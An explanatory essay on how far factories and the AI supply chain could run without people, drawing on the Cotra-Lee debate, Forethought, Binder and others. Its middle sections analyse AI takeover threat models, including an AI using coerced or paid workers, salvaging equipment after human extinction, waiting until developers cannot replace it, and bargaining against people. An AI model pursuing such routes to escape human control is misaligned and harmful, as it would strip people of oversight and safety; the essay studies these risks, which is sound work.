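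The 11% figure is weak evidence about factories because the model covers judgements about images and leaves out the cost of robot hands, machine downtime and broken parts. The model also assumes that workers can be hired at a given wage, so it doesn't apply to an owner who can't hire anybody. Paying for the last halving makes sense for that owner as long as the whole system is worth having.

Existing organisations slow automation too. The *'tech economics' directory* on Gwern.net argues that companies have built their processes around human workers and must redesign them to benefit from new technology. If so, the current level of automation is a poor guide to how much a factory designed from scratch could automate.

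### Drexler's alternative to robots copying robots

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the usual picture of robots building more robots is misleading. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that humanoids are too expensive, clumsy and slow for mass production. Factories already do most of their work with simple machines that repeat a single motion.

He uses the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A chain of 1,000 single-motion devices, each passing the product to the next, finishes as many products as 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make a whole product. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products for the same money.

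Whether this would suit Forte depends on how many arms are needed. If a robot takes one minute for each of the 306 actions and works 8,000 hours a year, it makes about 1,570 arms a year. On the same figures, a chain of 306 devices costs as much as 3.06 robots, which together make 4,800 arms a year. Above that number, the chain is cheaper. But it can make an arm every six seconds, so a workshop that needed 100 arms would use it for ten minutes and then need a different chain for its next product. A few slow, adaptable robots make more sense for small numbers.

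This comparison leaves out the cost of designing the chain, which Drexler sees as the main bottleneck. He expects AI to remove much of that cost by designing the product together with the machines that make it, and fitting both to the available tools. Computer-controlled mills and 3D printers would then make the parts for each new machine. As an early example, he cites a Chinese company's chess-playing robot, which needed an arm that would have raised the price to around $40,000. The company's head told the BBC that using AI in the engineering had cut the cost to $1,000.

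Snap-together parts, like those in the Snappy printer, could eliminate most of the 185 actions in Forte's assembly that involve screws, nuts, washers and inserts, but the joints might be weaker and harder to take apart for repair. The cables and wires would remain unless the designer also replaced the cable drives and built the wiring into the structure.

Drexler's view fits the evidence from large factories well, and it weakens the case for humanoids as the main production machines. It is less helpful for a system that has to run without people. He calls the assembly of unique machines one of the hardest jobs to automate and one of the least important, because it doesn't happen often. That is true for a company that can send in a technician, but in a system without people, robots would have to do even a job that comes up once a year, and they would have had little practice at it.

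## Whether dependence on people limits what AI systems could do

AI models run on chips in data centres, and people build, power and repair both. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler thought it reasonable to expect machines to treat people kindly, because machines could not exist without people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from his remark. A more recent version of the idea is that an AI system that still depended on people could not kill them all without destroying itself. This is a good argument that such a system would not cause human extinction, but people could lose control of AI long before it stopped depending on them.

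### Self-sufficiency and extinction

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Her definition covers the software, the chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

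To survive without people, AI systems would have to constantly maintain power lines, cooling systems and buildings, which all wear out. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies of themselves on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build more data centres and power plants. They would also have to find new materials when the old sources ran out, and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms. This amounts to full closure for a whole industrial economy, with no interventions by people.

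Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what companies have built as well as on what the models can do. A model might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still do that work, the robots it would need may not exist.

Cotra chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would die out too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four things AI would need to cause extinction, because it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. His condition is easier to meet, since the systems would only have to last until humans were extinct, not copy themselves forever.

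Other disasters don't require AI systems to be self-sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may prosper but can never regain influence over their future. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical tasks.

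### What an AI system would lose

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes the fullest case that dependence protects people. It argues that data centres need electricity from a grid whose plants people operate and whose many parts break and need replacing. The chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a supply chain in which only a few companies can do each step, often on different continents. Much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI system that killed all these people would therefore lose the means of keeping itself running.

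AI Impacts argues that even a very capable system could not be sure it had worked out how to do everything itself until it tried. If the supply chain depended on 100 separate skills, and the system had a 99% chance of getting each one right without practice, it would have only a 37% chance of getting them all right.

Skilled robot hands would not remove this risk, since even people with capable hands have to learn a trade. The system could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

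The calculation is too pessimistic if the system can try again after a failure. Cotra expects advanced AI to do unfamiliar jobs badly at first and then improve by trial and error. The risk therefore depends on how many failures the system could survive, which depends on its stock of spare parts and power.

AI Impacts also assumes that the system has long-term goals and so wants to survive. A system without such goals might not care about surviving, although it would also have less reason to seek control of the world. Some people kill others and then themselves, and a person who used AI to cause mass deaths might also accept dying. A system could also overestimate its abilities. Dependence on people is therefore more useful against careful systems than reckless ones.

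One reader complained that AI Impacts had not approached the problem as an AI system trying to solve it would, and so had missed partial solutions. The main ones are to have people do the physical work, rely on existing equipment, or wait.

### People as hands

An AI system can do without robots if people do the physical work for it, whether for pay, out of conviction or under threat. In Luisa Rodriguez's account of an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one possible step towards a robot economy is for AI to use phones to coach unskilled workers through construction jobs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate a similar idea, a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do.

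Coaching workers through an earpiece would make more of them interchangeable, but some specialists would remain hard to replace. A beginner with good instructions could change a reel of components or clear tangled metal shavings. Fitting a part inside a vacuum chamber without contaminating it might still take months of practice, because spoken instructions can't convey how tight a seal should feel.

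AI Impacts answers that the system would need all the relevant people to cooperate, who live in many countries and work for many employers. Winning them over seems much harder than persuading one small group.

This answer is weaker than it looks, since most of these people already do the work for wages. The technicians who keep the grid running for homes and hospitals also keep it running for data centres. An AI system would not have to persuade them of anything as long as ordinary life continued. But people would then have to stay alive, fed and reasonably well organised. Relying on human labour could therefore help a system gain control, but not cause early extinction.

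People who do essential work may still live badly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the computer scientist David Duvenaud says Western states have treated people well for the last 200 to 300 years because they needed them. He adds that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." But slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved and still treated them brutally.

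### Living off what people left behind

If people were gone but their equipment remained, an AI system could run on a small part of that equipment while its robots learned to make replacements. It would not have to rebuild modern industry in its current form, which companies designed to keep costs low. For example, it could draw chip patterns with slow electron beams instead of using ASML's machines, since it would have no customers waiting.

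The main rejoinder is that the old equipment would wear out before the system could replace it. How convincing this is depends on the equipment. Chips might last a long time. If the system ran 10,000 at once, had a million in total and got six years of use from each, they would last:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 6 = 600 years

Chips also age in storage, so the real figure would be lower, but they would probably not be the first thing to run out.

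Power is a more immediate problem, because a grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels can work without a grid. If each chip and its cooling used one kilowatt, and the panels averaged 15% of their rated output, 10,000 chips would need about 67 megawatts of panels, the capacity of one fairly large solar farm. The panels would last 25 to 30 years, though the batteries and electronics connected to them would fail sooner.

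Robots are the weakest point. By Yang's count, companies shipped about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Suppose all of them survived, each joint lasted 20,000 working hours, and the robots stripped broken machines for spares so efficiently that they used up every joint. The total would be:

22,000 × 20,000 = 440 million robot-hours

That is enough to keep about 3,000 robots working 20 hours a day for 20 years. They would have to maintain the power supply and the data centre, and recreate mining, chemical production and chip making. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people support today's AI systems. The surviving system could start much smaller, but 3,000 robots with hands like today's seem far too few.

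The system could extend this time by building cruder robots from car parts, factory machines and household motors. If each robot built an average of 0.8 others before it wore out, there would be 110,000 robots in total, including the original 22,000 humanoids, before the last one wore out. If each built more than one, the number would grow until the salvaged motors and electronics ran out. Robots built from scrap would probably be less reliable than the originals, so each generation might also build fewer than the last.

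The system would also need the workers' tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far this applies to AI. Cotra expects companies to train models on chip workers' tacit knowledge because automating their work would be profitable. Those models would still have the knowledge after the workers were gone. Without such training, they would have to rediscover it with a shrinking number of robots.

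Salvage could plausibly keep a small AI population running for years. The population would still not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because it could not copy itself indefinitely until it made its own chips. A system that cared about the distant future would be taking a large risk by relying on salvage when it could wait.

### Waiting for the economy to automate itself

Companies already spend heavily on automation for reasons unrelated to helping AI survive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy that gradually replaces human labour and directs increasing amounts of land, energy and materials to AI. People might then find necessities harder to afford, and eventually impossible to get. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that each gain in efficiency deepens reliance on AI, until nobody can remove it from essential infrastructure without risking collapse.

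The robots could arrive in the same way. RAND warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots in ordinary use serve hostile AI. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices for networked machines could reduce the danger.

The best answer to AI Impacts' point about testing is that an AI system would not need to practise chip making on its own if companies paid for the practice. Every factory that ran for a month without people would be evidence that part of the supply chain could operate without them, and its owners would probably publicize it.

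Ordinary automation might still stop short of self-sufficiency. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, which fits the economics of assembling a robot arm. A few manual steps in each of thousands of plants would be enough to keep AI dependent on people. Cotra replies that AI companies have a strong reason to go further, because they want more chips than manufacturers can supply. If suppliers automated slowly, AI companies could take over those steps. This is plausible for chip plants but less so for the small firms that supply them with valves, seals or chemicals.

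Waiting also carries risks for an AI system. Developers may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, and people get more time to find and correct dangerous systems. They could also keep some work for themselves. Yamakawa (2024) notes in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that people might delay AI's physical independence to preserve their bargaining power. He warns that this could make relations with AI more hostile if the systems had the goal of surviving.

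Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, energy and the ability to copy hardware. He asked language models to rate how difficult each would be with different amounts of human help, and concluded that help could greatly speed up the process. The ratings are weak evidence because they repeat what the models learned from people. But the conclusion makes sense, since people can supply missing parts and fix early failures. By giving this help, people could end AI's dependence on them.

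### Control while people still do the work

An AI system might be able to gain control before full automation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios lists better long-term planning and access to real-world systems among the things AI would still need. These depend mostly on software and on what people let AI operate. Self-sufficiency also requires mines, factories and robots, so it could come later than the ability to take control.

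Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous simply by outnumbering people and holding more resources. Greater numbers could help these systems manage people who do physical work for them, though numbers alone would not let the systems do that work themselves.

The rejoinder is that workers could stop working. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how much this threat is worth. Let *θ* be the share of its full output that an AI system could produce alone if it had all the resources. If it doesn't care about people, the most it would give up to keep their help is:

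largest share of resources for people = 1 − *θ*

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive for people. They would then need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If an AI system could produce only half its output alone, it would give people up to 50%, so both sides could gain. If it could produce 90% alone, it would give them at most 10%. People would then be worse off than before AI existed, even though the system would still lose a tenth of its output without them.

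People might also be able to damage the system if bargaining failed. A threat to destroy 15% of its potential output would raise the limit from 10% to 25%, which is enough in this example. But the same amount of damage becomes a smaller share of that output as AI grows more productive.

Mohseni treats people as a single party in most of the results, which probably makes people's position look stronger than it is. Real workers compete with each other, and a general strike at power plants would also cut off their own homes. By then people might also depend on AI for food deliveries, medicine and payments. Sienicki and Sienicki give this dependence as one reason an off switch might not be enough.

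Lo and Zhao also find that protection can fade before dependence ends. In their model, AI systems that share software or equipment sometimes fail together, and people prefer to restore the ones that have helped them. Helping people slows a system's growth in normal times, so it pays only if human repairs matter enough. Selection stops favouring helpful systems once:

self-repair capacity ÷ human repair capacity ≥ *p*/((1 − *p*) × *c*)

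Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and *c* is the share of growth that a system gives up by helping people. With *p* at 2% and *c* at 10%, the limit is about 0.2, so helpfulness would disappear once systems could repair themselves about a fifth as well as people could, even if people always restored the right systems.

The model is more reassuring about extinction. If AI systems cannot repair themselves at all, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so failures reduce the number of AI systems too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this stops AI from driving the human population to zero, though people could still become fewer or poorer.

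### How many people would AI need?

Self-sufficiency is all-or-nothing, but AI systems' dependence on people can shrink gradually. Cotra would like a map of the whole AI production stack, from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centres, showing how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She would then track how the number of people needed changes over time. She guesses that tens of millions are needed today. Lee gives a similar figure for a society in which AI makes all the major decisions and people follow instructions.

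Employment figures overstate how many people AI systems need, because they include people whose work a machine could do at a higher price. A count of essential technicians would be too low, because technicians need food, housing and doctors. The number also depends on the task. Keeping a few thousand copies of a model running for a year takes far fewer people than making chips for millions more.

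Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands, because the remaining jobs are widely scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone still has to be at the mine. If the stack has 10,000 sites that each need one person present at all times, and covering the shifts takes five people per site, the total is 50,000 people, however little work each of them does.

Longer unattended runs could greatly reduce AI's dependence on people, even if every job still needed some human work. If each site could run for a month without help, a travelling pair might look after 20 sites, and 1,000 people could cover all 10,000.

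An AI population that needs tens of millions of people needs a working society, and large groups within it could refuse to help. Cotra points out that if the AI population needs only thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more realistic. If each person independently has a 1% chance of refusing and warning others, the chance that nobody does is 37% with 100 people and 0.004% with 1,000.

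Real groups would not behave so neatly, because supporters who had volunteered would be less likely to refuse, and frightened workers might follow one another. The example still shows why a large workforce is a safeguard, apart from the skills it provides.

A small workforce would also change the balance of power among people. Mohseni considers which humans would keep their leverage, and they may be only a small group. If AI needed a few hundred technicians, those technicians might bargain for good treatment while everyone else had nothing to offer. The machines' owners could also have strong leverage if the AI followed their orders.

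### What a small workshop would add

A small automated workshop would help most with salvage and repair. It could make brackets, shafts, gears and simple bearings, and perhaps wind new motor coils. If its parts could fix four out of five robot failures, only one failure in five would use a bought spare, so the stock of spares would last five times as long. In the example of the 22,000 humanoids, that could keep about 15,000 robots, instead of 3,000, working for 20 years. The workshop would also reduce the number of people needed to make and deliver spare parts.

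A workshop that repaired its own machines would not replace the rest of the supply chain, because the workshop and the AI directing it would both still need vitamin parts, the components the workshop cannot make. A workshop the size of a garage also could not maintain a national grid or purify silicon for a chip industry. If one workshop repaired its own machines for ten years, that would be an impressive achievement, but it would remove very little of AI's present dependence on people.

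That would change if capable AI needed much less computing power. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how the best systems rely on large data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling, and on expensive chips, with one company dominating their supply and another their manufacture. If much smaller systems became capable enough, AI would be no more tied to particular buildings and suppliers than ordinary software is. Existing chips could then run many more AI systems, and worn-out robots, which a small workshop could help to repair, would become a larger part of the problem.

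## How soon AI systems could run their own production

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient, able to keep running and multiplying without people. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten, or by early 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

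Lee and Cotra disagree less about software than a reader might infer from these numbers. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robots to use them. He allows 10–20 years just to get from a good prototype robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote job in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems might control enough machinery to produce more of themselves within another year or two.

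Cotra's forecast also includes the chance that AI invents microscopic or biological machines instead of using ordinary robots. She doesn't give an estimate for robots alone, but it would presumably be lower.

### Brains or bodies

Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots, but few do useful work. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack intelligence, as self-driving cars did. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which have to grip an object firmly enough to pick it up without crushing it.

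One way to test whether a robot's body is limiting it is to let a person control it. If the person can do a job through the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough for that job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have also farmed and welded with split hooks that have no sense of touch.

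Recent tests mostly support Cotra on this point. On real two-armed robots, a new OpenAI model succeeded about twice as often as a model from two months earlier. Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if designers gave other machines bigger knobs. His case therefore depends more on how long robots last and what they cost to repair.

### Building 100 million robots

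*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Yang's count of 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 fits that pace. But the trend started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Factories buy about 570,000 robot arms a year for productive work, and that number doubles only every eight years.

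Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots soars at the end of 2027 because they can do most manual jobs. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components would be precision gears for the joints, and the world's entire current output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers could plausibly expand 10- to 30-fold, since making these gears requires micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and no cleanroom. On these assumptions, factories could plausibly make 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

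These figures make it possible to check Lee's 10–20 years. Suppose production starts at 10 million a year and doubles every year after that. The time *t* until the total reaches 100 million is:

10 million ÷ ln 2 × (2ᵗ − 1) = 100 million, so *t* ≈ 3 years

Starting from 5 million a year, it takes about four years. The world could therefore have 100 million robots six or seven years after the first good ones, sooner than Lee expects. To meet Cotra's date of early 2036, good robots would have to arrive by about 2029. Lee's doubts about the next twenty years make sense only if good robots are unlikely before about 2040 or something else holds back production.

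Wear is the most likely thing to do so. Once production levels off, the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts:

working robots = annual output × average working life

If factories made 10 million robots a year, the number in service would level off at 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, and at 5 million if each lasted six months.

Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If another robot could replace the motor on site in five hours, and robots work 20 hours a day, repairs would take about 5 hours for every 140 hours of work. A group of robots of any size could tolerate that loss. But each robot would use about 50 motors a year, so the group would need a large and constant supply of spares.

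### Why delivery robots spread slowly

Lee is cautious partly because a much simpler machine, the delivery robot, spread more slowly than he expected. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship delivered lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon in most places. Lee suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took time, that people still had to maintain them, and that profit margins were low.

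He makes a similar point about Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. Ten years ago its software handled about 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

FANUC's experience supports him. The company opened its "unmanned" robot plant in 1981 and is still trying to reduce staff at other factories. But a lunch delivery earns very little and a person can do it cheaply, whereas extra output from a chip plant is worth much more. The slow spread of delivery robots is therefore weaker evidence about the AI supply chain than about low-margin services.

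Four-legged robots have spread faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that 81,000 were produced in 2025, with output doubling every ten months, and some models now cost about $1,600. Buyers use them mainly for inspection, security and surveillance, which require little handling of objects. This growth is good evidence that robot production can increase quickly, but not that robots can do repairs.

### What chip workers know

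Lee also doubts that AI would have the tacit knowledge to run chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work, and expects more capable systems to learn the rest from textbooks and experiments.

AI systems could learn some tacit knowledge from production data. A chip plant's control system records settings and measurements for each batch, so a model could learn which settings prevent a fault even if no engineer wrote them down. Repairs are harder to learn this way. A maintenance log might record that a technician replaced a sticking part, but not how the technician could feel that it was sticking. The laboratory robot that learned to open a spring-locked drawer shows that robots can acquire some of this knowledge by practising, at least for one movement at a time.

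Experiments in a chip plant can also be slow. Each layer of a chip takes 1 to 1.5 days to make. If a fault shows up once the layer is complete, ten attempts in a row take about two weeks. If it shows up only in the finished chip, which takes about 12 weeks to make, ten attempts take more than two years. The plant could try several settings at once, and simulations might rule out bad ones, but an AI system that thinks faster would not shorten the time needed to process each wafer.

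The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned the shortage of trained workers for new American chip plants as a reason to automate. Lee replied that the shortage might reflect how hard it is to pass on Taiwanese expertise. Both may be right, in which case the plants that would gain the most from automation would also be the hardest to automate.

### Who pays to automate the last task

Lee questions whether removing the remaining people from a chip plant would be very profitable. The owner would save thousands of salaries, but the machines might not run any faster. Cotra thinks the profit would come from building more plants to relieve the shortage of AI chips. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that once AI had the necessary skills, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay its adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

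Companies have a strong profit motive to automate most tasks but a weaker one to automate the last few. Binder, who expects very fast growth, calculates that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the one that remains. An industry could therefore become far more productive and still be no closer to running without people.

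That would probably delay full automation rather than prevent it. If output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in a little over four years. Labour for the remaining task would then become scarce, giving companies a new reason to automate it. Binder expects somebody to have solved the problem by then.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work for the small suppliers that have less to gain from automation. She compares these robots with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, whereas earlier software handled arithmetic and chess separately. If physical skills develop the same way, a valve maker would not have to pay for its own research. That would weaken the argument that automating the last few percent costs more than it saves.

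Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper, specialised machines, with a person nearby to bring parts and make repairs. Almost every factory described so far works this way. Cotra's argument depends on general-purpose robots becoming cheap and reliable, which has not happened yet.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later article on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of a sector into three thresholds. Each depends on what would happen if people stopped working in it:

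| Stage | Output if all the people stopped work |
|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Falls to zero |
| Adequacy | Falls, but not to zero |
| Parity | Falls less than it would if the AI systems stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Rises, because people were only getting in the way |

Farming has not reached adequacy, because yields would fall to zero without people, even though they would probably also fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines. Chess is past supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

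Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip-making equipment, power plants and everything else that AI systems need. She thinks research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from much less data. Progress in AI production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

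AI systems cannot yet run their own production adequately. Factories can run without people for a night or a weekend, but self-sufficient AI would need them to do so over the long term. In the earlier example of 100 machines, removing people reduces output by 8% over one night, 86% over a month, and almost 100% over a year.

Every essential industry in the supply chain also has to be able to run without people. If 99 could but the hundredth could not, AI production would continue only until the hundredth industry's products ran out. Individual industries could therefore progress rapidly for years before AI production reached adequacy, which might then happen suddenly. Cotra adds that people might not notice when a sector reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand it over to machines that could barely run it.

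### Forethought's industrial explosion

Once machines can do all the work of making more machines, production could grow much faster than it does today. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes this growth in three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and other sensors. Forethought estimates that more productive workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This seems optimistic without more equipment, because even a perfectly directed worker has to wait for a printer that melts 14 cubic centimetres of steel an hour.

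The next stage is autonomous factories, in which robots and other machines together produce all the parts for more factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. Forethought expects smaller machines to copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can absorb materials more quickly. Feynman made a similar argument about size for his Autofac.

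Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of autonomous factories in two ways. The first compares the value that American manufacturing adds each year with the value of its equipment and buildings. The figures for 2022 are $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion, though the essay misprints both as billions:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought then assumes that AI could run the same equipment two to four times as productively, which shortens the doubling time to about a year or less.

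The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, twice as productively, would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied this fast would soon need new factories, and building them quickly would be very expensive. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to one or two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the human planning and management whose cost is included in today's robot prices.

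The essay's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes that "a few years" is likely at first. The longer figure seems safer because the equipment in American factories depends on mines, power stations and roads that the one-year estimate leaves out.

Growth would also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. From other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on:

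3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

If the acceleration never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so some limit would have to stop it. Forethought suggests that the shortest doubling time could be days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

### A year to double an economy

Binder uses a more detailed method that also goes back to von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate the fastest growth of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. The calculation draws on official tables that show what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others, and how much equipment it owns. Robots and computing replace the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of articles, adds further costs one at a time. With factories running day and night except for realistic maintenance, the results are:

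| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and factories without offices or other facilities for people, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months before accounting for consumption.

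These results look fairly robust as estimates of growth after full automation, since even robots and computing that cost ten times as much would only raise the doubling time in the second row to 1.5 years. They are of little use for predicting when full automation will arrive. The tables also measure goods in dollars, which can hide a missing part. A dollar's worth of pumps cannot replace a dollar's worth of lithography equipment, even if both count as machinery.

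Because the self-copying system here is an entire national economy, the results also say little about a small workshop.

Moving on from today's economy would take additional time because it has few autonomous robots and too few tools to build them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

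### Reinvestment and energy

Forethought's estimate assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledged that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, growth would be five times slower, so a doubling time of one year would become five years. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment much higher. Even if people consumed half of output, he estimates a doubling time of 20 months.

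Another reader raised a physical limit. A solar panel takes one to four years to produce as much energy as its own manufacture consumed, so a factory that runs on solar power cannot multiply faster than it can pay back this energy. The limit is slightly looser than the reader suggested, because new panels begin producing energy before the whole factory has doubled:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time

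For solar panels, that gives a minimum doubling time of 0.7 to 2.8 years, before counting batteries or the rest of the factory. Wind turbines generate the energy used to make them in about half a year, which would allow doubling in about four months. Thinner, less durable panels would also lower the limit, and a fast-growing economy has less need for panels that last 25 years. The objection makes doubling in weeks implausible with present solar technology, but it doesn't rule out doubling in a year or two.

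A third reader argued that land, raw materials and equipment would become expensive as labour became cheap. Binder's tables already include the equipment for mining, which accounts for only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power would then make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

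Even if these objections are correct, growth would not stay near today's rates once machines did all the work. A more serious objection is that machines may not be able to do all of it, including repairs.

### Machines that grow

Biological or microscopic machines could avoid most bottlenecks in ordinary manufacturing. Some bacteria copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They need no bearings, magnets or microchips, and they repair some of their own damage. Cotra can imagine very capable AI directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability.

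No one has shown that a robot factory can copy itself, but living organisms already do. The difficulty is getting them to do useful industrial work. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader proposed organisms that would multiply as fast as fruit flies and then merge into larger bodies that could build factories. The author replied that metamorphosis changes a single animal and doesn't combine millions of them, and that larger, more complex organisms usually reproduce more slowly. It is also unclear how such organisms would receive new instructions.

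Evolution would cause further trouble. Making products for someone else uses energy, so variants that stopped would tend to multiply faster than those that continued. Designers could try to prevent mutations, but organisms that could not evolve would be more vulnerable to evolving parasites and predators.

Fast-growing organisms also would not supply the processors that AI runs on. Either the organisms would have to operate chip plants, or AI would have to move to a completely different kind of computer. Ginkgo's six months of experiments with GPT-5 produced only a cheaper recipe for a known protein, and finding one is much easier than designing a controllable organism.

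Lee accepts that far more capable AI would probably solve these problems eventually, but he thinks doing so might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. There is some chance that such AI will let AI systems run their own production sooner than expected, but present evidence gives little basis for estimating when.

### What to watch

Cotra and Lee would look for many of the same signs over the next two or three years, including how quickly robot production grows and how well the robots work. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would move his earlier if robots became cheap and easy to repair, or if their numbers rose rapidly even without very good hands.

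| Indicator | Position now | Would support Cotra | Would support Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production | About 16,000 in 2025 | About 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, mostly for productive work | Growth stalls once laboratories and showrooms have enough |
| Time between repairs | Companies rarely publish it | Months, with robots doing most repairs | Days or weeks, with technicians doing them |
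| Precision gears | Enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year | More than four times as many by 2030 | Little growth beyond current plans |
| Chip-plant staff per wafer | Companies rarely publish it | Fewer maintenance technicians as well as operators | Fewer operators but as many technicians |
| Unattended running | Usually up to a weekend in well-documented cases | Months, including maintenance | Longer nights and weekends only |

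The figure of 200,000 comes from Denain and Rivière, who assume that growth in humanoid production slows somewhat from its recent pace. What the robots do matters more than how many are built, because thousands could go to showrooms without replacing any workers.

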